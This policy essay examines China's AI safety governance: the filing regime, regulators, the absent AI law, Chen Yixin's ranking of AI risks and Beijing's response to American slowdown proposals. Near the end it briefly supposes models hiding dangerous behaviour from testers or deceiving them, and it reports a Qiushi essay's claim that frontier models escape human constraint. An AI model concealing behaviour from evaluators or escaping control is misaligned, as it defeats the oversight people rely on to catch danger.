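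State-backed testing has so far dealt mainly with more ordinary risks than loss of control. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the authorities began to build a new benchmark in July 2026, and the concerns it mentions are data leaks and hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact. Loss of control is thus well established in China's guidance documents, but it is only a small part of the country's tests and is not yet among the known grounds for refusing a filing.

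### The four mechanisms, applied to AI

Of the four mechanisms Xi ordered in 2019, risk assessment of decisions is the most developed for AI. The filing test is a compulsory assessment before a service is offered to the public, and regulators can block the launch. It does not cover the earlier decisions to train a model or use it in-house.

TC260's catalogue, updated every year, is a form of research and judgment. It lists kinds of danger, but Xi's monitoring and early-warning system would need a steady supply of reports about accidents and near misses to spot early signs of trouble. CAICT found in January 2026 that companies kept such information to themselves, had no common channel for sharing it, and had no agreed procedure for reporting a risk, assessing it and repairing the fault.

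The same lack of shared information makes coordination harder. Institutions also lack a common standard for testing models. They use different methods and data, so their results are hard to compare. Wang, the CAC official, also wanted closer cooperation where AI overlaps with data security and personal information protection.

A filing number ties each public service to a provider, and the third Framework tells companies to build safety into every stage from design to withdrawal. The law is less clear about who is liable when several firms have contributed to a harmful product. In an interview with Legal Daily, Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, lists the division of liability among developers, providers and users as a task for the next three to five years.

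### Who is in charge?

Several bodies share the work, and their powers differ a good deal.

| Body | Work on AI safety/security | Effect on developers |
|---|---|---|
| CAC | Approves public generative AI, issues most rules, runs campaigns | Binding |
| TC260, under the CAC | Writes the Framework and test standards | Voluntary, except where filing relies on them |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Drafts ethics rules with other ministries, has its own AI standards committee | Mostly guidance so far |
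| National Development and Reform Commission | Plans the use of AI in industry, promotes the AI law | Indirect |
| State Council and national legislature | Prepare and pass laws | Binding once in force |
| Supreme People's Court | Guides judges in AI disputes | Through lawsuits |

The CAC comes closest to being in overall charge, since it can keep a product off the market and guides TC260, the committee that defines the risks. But its authority grew out of policing the internet, and the filing regime still reflects this. In July 2025, the industry ministry's committee published its own guide to AI safety standards, which overlaps with TC260's work. The state security minister has also made proposals on AI.

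China has no obvious single centre for technical expertise either. At the start of 2025 it had no national AI safety institute, though the city governments of Beijing and Shanghai had each founded a local one. Singer mentions a China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as China's equivalent of a national institute, and he saw the April 2025 session as a sign of its growing influence. However, advising the leadership does not in itself give an organisation the power to inspect models.

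Zhang and Li, the economists who wrote about the plenum's clause in early 2025, proposed a design for the whole system. Government agencies would lead, with support from markets and professional communities. The agencies would coordinate their work and use both compulsory tools, such as laws, and advisory ones, such as standards. Zhang and Li also wanted the state to set the scope of supervision, its technical requirements and its "bottom-line principles" (底线原则, which the English abstract mistranslates as "priority rule").

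The resulting system has been called "1+N". In Chinese policy writing, the "1" usually stands for one general law or document and the "N" for the specialised rules beneath it. On that reading, China has built much of the "N" but still has no general law or document to serve as the "1".

### The missing AI law

In May 2024, two months before the plenum, the State Council listed an AI law as "under preparation". That July, a legislative official said lawmakers would proceed step by step and prefer to adapt existing rules. In its 2026 plan, the State Council instead promised to speed up "comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of AI", according to Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026). The legislature's own plan, published the same day, called for research and drafting, with a review "as circumstances warrant" rather than by a set date.

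Zhi defends the delay, arguing that AI has so many uses that a general law written too early would consist of empty principles. Rules for particular fields can be precise, he argues, and court cases and local laws supply experience for a later national law. Until then, he wants officials to apply "bottom-line thinking" by making full use of existing law. His argument works well for face-swapping or biased algorithms, where regulators can learn from many small cases, but less well for a danger that might first appear as a disaster. Zhi also wants lawmakers to raise algorithm filing and safety assessment from ministry rules to a higher level of law, to give them more authority.

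Pressure for an AI law has grown during 2026. The Hong Kong Economic Journal's *加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業* (2026) reports that in the summer a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, called for faster legislation and stronger risk monitoring, and spoke of AI's impact on the economy and jobs. On 3 November, NDRC official Wang Ruomeng promised faster work on a "foundational, comprehensive" law and on safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. China still had no such law when Caixin reported the promise the next day.

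Wang was speaking at a press conference on the current five-year plan (2026–2030). China Daily's report on it, *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026), focused on China's plan to spread AI through more of its industries to find new sources of growth.

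## Which AI risks come first, and does the doctrine favour slowing development?

Chen Yixin, China's Minister of State Security, put political security first and hacking second when he listed the risks of AI in September 2026. He did not give loss of human control its own heading. Under the doctrine, officials are supposed to guard against dangerous AI but also avoid depending on foreign technology, so it does not clearly favour slowing development. Beijing has dismissed American calls to slow down, though some Chinese specialists are more open to the idea.

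### Chen Yixin's six risks

Chen, who had spelled out Xi's four mechanisms in 2019, now runs China's main civilian intelligence agency. His article came out on 13 September in a magazine that the CAC publishes. He called on officials to "effectively prevent and defuse" AI security risks, according to Caixin, and so applied the doctrine's verbs to AI, as TC260 had done in 2024. JRJ, a financial news site, reprinted his list. In his order, the risks are:

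1. Political security. "Hostile forces" use deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts to mass-produce political rumours at low cost. Chen calls this a direct threat to China's political system and ideology. As evidence of AI's reach, he gives a figure of more than 500 million users in China by June 2026.
2. Hacking. Chen names two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as the mark of a new stage in which AI attacks AI. Some states and groups can now find software flaws in bulk and link them into attacks automatically, which endangers China's critical infrastructure.
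3. Espionage and leaks. Foreign agencies use AI to collect and sift data, while Chinese users feed sensitive material into foreign products. Chen also mentions open-source AI agents nicknamed "lobsters", popular in early 2026, which outsiders could control remotely.
4. Foreign monopoly. Countries with a lead in models and computing power use trade blacklists, technical controls and closed systems to keep advanced technology from others.
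5. Social governance. Opaque algorithms and contaminated training data can magnify prejudice, nobody knows who is liable for an automated decision, and the law lags behind.
6. War. The side whose algorithms perceive, judge and strike more accurately gains the initiative. Chen's example is the conflict between Iran and the United States and Israel.

The user figure shows how widely AI has spread, but not that hostile forces have achieved anything with it. The second risk is better supported, because Chen can cite specific models and what they do.

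China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) lists Chen's remedies, which include a supervision platform to monitor AI risks and give early warning, stronger security reviews, closer coordination between departments, and research into where AI is heading. He also wants faster work on specific laws covering AI research, development, use and oversight. Laws on research and development could cover a model still in the laboratory, which the CAC's filing regime does not. But Chen also wants more research into chips and software, and his listed remedies do not include asking Chinese developers to slow down.

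Chen's order matches the holistic national security concept, in which political security is the "root". Le Grand Continent's *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (2026), which translates the article, concludes that the Party worries most about keeping political control. That is probably right about Chen's ministry, whose job is to catch spies and subversives, but other parts of the Party-state start with other risks. The official study guide of 2024 began with employment, which is not among Chen's headings. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan finds that fear of AI-driven unemployment has risen sharply over the past two years and, as far as outsiders can tell, has reached senior officials. Chen's list is therefore good evidence of the security services' priorities, but weaker evidence of the Politburo's.

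### Why hacking moved up

Hacking is the only frontier risk (a large-scale danger from the most capable AI) with a clear place in Chen's list. AFP's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers concentrated until recently on more immediate problems such as deepfakes and child safety, but that the hacking ability of the top models is changing this. In one case, Californian programmers announced that AI had helped them write a "worm", a program that spreads by itself, that could compromise millions of accounts on WeChat, China's dominant messaging app.

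The scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University had given a similar warning in April, when they met Western colleagues in London and signed a joint statement with them. The signatories said that groups with limited technical skill could acquire some of the cyberattack methods of states within a year, as Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reports.

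Officials don't need to believe in superintelligence to take seriously a model that can break into a power grid. Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI, told AFP that Beijing sees AI as very useful and manageable through regulation, like electricity or the car, and not as a "god-in-a-box". Such a model fits that view quite well, because it is a dangerous product that threatens infrastructure the state already has a duty to protect.

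However, the threat that Chen describes comes from American models, and testing Chinese models would do little to reduce it. China would need better defences, which probably means more capable AI of its own. Jia Zijian, the founder of a Singapore-based AI company, told AFP that China is exposed if the other side can crack codes and passwords and "we lack defences". Concern about hacking can therefore speed up Chinese development as easily as restrain it.

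Loss of control has received more attention outside Chen's article. On 16 November the Party's theory journal *Qiushi* carried an essay signed Qing Yuan, who wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint. Qing Yuan added that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and could even threaten human survival. Qing Yuan presented this danger as more alarming than those covered earlier in the essay, including deepfakes, attacks on city water and power systems, and autonomous weapons.

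Jacques Thibodeau (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Thibodeau adds that some may take it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy, and that Qing Yuan does not call for slowing down. The proposed remedies are also much milder than the warnings. A follow-up on *Qiushi*'s website recommends that countries start with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and build trust from there. That may be realistic diplomacy, but it delays cooperation on the danger the essay treats as gravest.

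### Falling behind is also a major risk

Chen's fourth risk, foreign technology controls, makes the doctrine hard to use as an argument for caution. If those controls threaten national security, so does anything that keeps China dependent on foreign technology, including a slowdown at home. Xin Ming's five bottom lines in *Study Times* also include control of key technologies. According to a common Party saying, failure to develop is the greatest threat to security (不发展是最大的不安全).

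Taken literally, the saying would rule out any safety measure that reduced growth at all, because the measure would increase the greatest threat in order to reduce a smaller one. But the Party's 2024 study guide told officials to give up growth that comes "at the expense of safety", so they can't always take the saying literally. It makes more sense as a warning to regulators that delay also does harm.

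Bottom-line thinking, or planning from the outcome that must not happen, doesn't rank the two dangers either. In an invented example, regulators can release a powerful model now or hold it back for six months of tests. Releasing it now carries a 2% chance of a disastrous cyberattack and a 10% chance of lasting dependence on American technology. Waiting cuts the chance of an attack to 1% but raises the chance of dependence to 15%. Both choices leave some chance of each outcome, so a rule that neither may happen excludes both. An official could still decide by comparing the harms, because waiting is better if the attack would be more than five times as bad as the dependence, but the doctrine provides no such ratio.

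One instruction that Chen attributes to Xi offers a more promising way to rank them. In Cowhig's translation, innovation should be the "primary driving force" and security the "baseline requirement". In effect, developers must meet a minimum standard of safety and may then go as fast as they can. This rule is workable once somebody has set the minimum. The *Qiushi* follow-up similarly gives companies room to experiment within safety "red lines" that nobody may cross, but it does not specify where the lines are.

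One could also rank the dangers by whether the country could recover from them. In 2015 Xi wanted China to be able to get through any major risk that occurred. A country that falls behind can catch up, at least in principle, but nobody could recover from a disaster that ended human control. On that reasoning, loss of control should come first, even if it is much less likely than falling behind. Qing Yuan wrote of a threat to human survival but did not draw this conclusion.

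In practice, leaders seem to set the balance between development and security according to circumstances. The legal scholar Zou Xuegeng describes balancing the two as continual adjustment with no end point, and rejects the idea that strict rules are always safe and loose ones always dangerous. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) find that the emphasis has moved in cycles between control and growth since 2017, depending on how China judged its own technological and economic position. If they are right, China would loosen AI regulation when it thought it was falling behind, even if the models had become more dangerous.

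### Brakes and a fast horse

China's leaders usually deny that they have to choose between AI safety and development. In the January 2025 speech where he called disorderly competition a "grey rhino", Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared safety measures to a car's brakes, without which a driver can't press the accelerator with confidence.

On 17 July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi said that AI should be like a horse that runs both fast and steadily. The state broadcaster CCTV explained that running fast meant development, running steadily meant security, and China could not neglect either.

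In both images, speed depends on safety, and this is often true. A company can sell more of a product that customers trust, and one bad accident can set back a whole industry. *People's Daily* also called safety and controllability an increasingly important precondition for high-quality development on 1 December 2026. The images are less helpful when a test shows that a model is dangerous and nobody knows how to fix it. A driver whose brakes have failed has to stop, but neither Ding's comparison nor Xi's includes a rule for when a regulator should order a developer to stop.

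In his speech, Xi also called for AI to remain "always under human control" and for timely improvements to the measures against loss of control, Xinhua reported. He asked for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, as he had at the Politburo session of April 2025. But he also told regulators to judge precisely how much control to apply, described AI as a new engine of world growth, and asked countries to oppose the overstretching of "national security" in AI. The last point is a complaint about American export controls. It is in tension with China's own holistic concept of national security, which is broader than that of most governments.

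### Beijing's answer to the American calls

In June and July 2026, leaders of American AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and executives at Anthropic, began to say that safety might require slower development, as did more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies. Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) report in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* that Chinese media covered some of these statements, but the government did not respond.

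It responded within days to an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published on 12 September. Amodei argued for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the development of the most capable models, but wrote that the United States could slow down only as far as its lead over authoritarian states allowed. To keep that lead, he wanted tighter controls on chip exports to China and a crackdown on Chinese "distillation", the training of one model on another's outputs.

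On 14 September the foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the American debate "fear-mongering" that would hamper global governance. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence that the United States wanted "technological hegemony". That article's title comes from a commentary in Global Times, a nationalist state newspaper. Two days later, experts told the newspaper that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate wanted to contain China, according to *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026).

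Some news outlets concluded that Xi had rejected an AI slowdown. ChinaTechNews' *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reports that both presidents had rejected it. It quotes Trump directly, but its only evidence for Xi's position is Guo's remark, which was about the American debate. Sheehan and Zhuang found that the official pushback overwhelmingly addressed how Amodei had written about China and only lightly addressed pacing itself. They argue that if a proposal also attacks the Party, the Party will always respond to the attack.

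Outside government, Sheehan and Zhuang found scepticism about a slowdown more often than rejection. Some Chinese commentators doubted Amodei's motives, and others doubted that a slowdown was feasible. A few influential people in AI policy told them privately that concern about frontier risks was growing and that there was interest in pacing as one response. These people may well be more worried than colleagues who do not talk to American researchers, and Sheehan and Zhuang say the wider community does not embrace the idea.

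The doctrine helps to explain the reaction. If China slowed down alone, it would reduce one major risk by increasing another. Amodei's plan looked even worse from Beijing, because China would face tighter chip controls whether or not anyone slowed down. But if both countries slowed by the same amount and could check on each other, China could reduce the danger from AI without becoming more dependent. The doctrine allows such a deal but does not require it. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told AFP that the obstacle is China's fear that others will use "security" to restrict its technology.

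Xi and Trump agreed in May 2026 to hold an official dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. They met again in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails". Thibodeau notes that China's short record of the meeting contains little more detail. Such guardrails need not involve slowing AI development.

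### Does political security crowd out other tests?

Putting political security first could shift safety testing towards censorship. The CAC's filing tests already deal largely with content, and regulators have a limited number of skilled testers. Regulators also have a stronger incentive to check for forbidden content than for dangerous capabilities. If a chatbot insults the Party, it causes a scandal the same day and superiors will want to know who approved it, whereas a model's undetected hacking ability may cause no trouble for years. Developers will also prepare for the test they face, and they can train a model to avoid forbidden subjects while leaving it able to attack a power station.

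Chen's proposed platform could have the same problem. It could collect reports of models that find software flaws and of users who spread rumours, but officials who followed his ranking of risks would start with the rumours.

A defender of the system can reply that the filing regime already lets Chinese regulators block a launch, a power that other countries are still debating. Adding questions about cyberattacks or pathogens would be far easier than creating a new regulator. The priority on political security does not rule this out. An AI system that disabled the power grid or escaped human control would also threaten the Party's rule, so leaders who believed in the danger would have every reason to test for it.

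The reply is persuasive for hacking, which Chen already ranks second and testers can measure by giving a model real software to break into. It is weaker for loss of control, because filing does not cover models inside the laboratory and a model might hide the behaviour testers are looking for.

Censorship could also keep early warnings from spreading. Kevin Xu, who runs a technology hedge fund in the United States, told AFP that China has much the same AI safety problems as America but that they "don't get litigated or go viral in public". Engineers who found that their company's model had deceived its testers might expect to be treated like the doctors in Wuhan, and a better filing test would not protect them.
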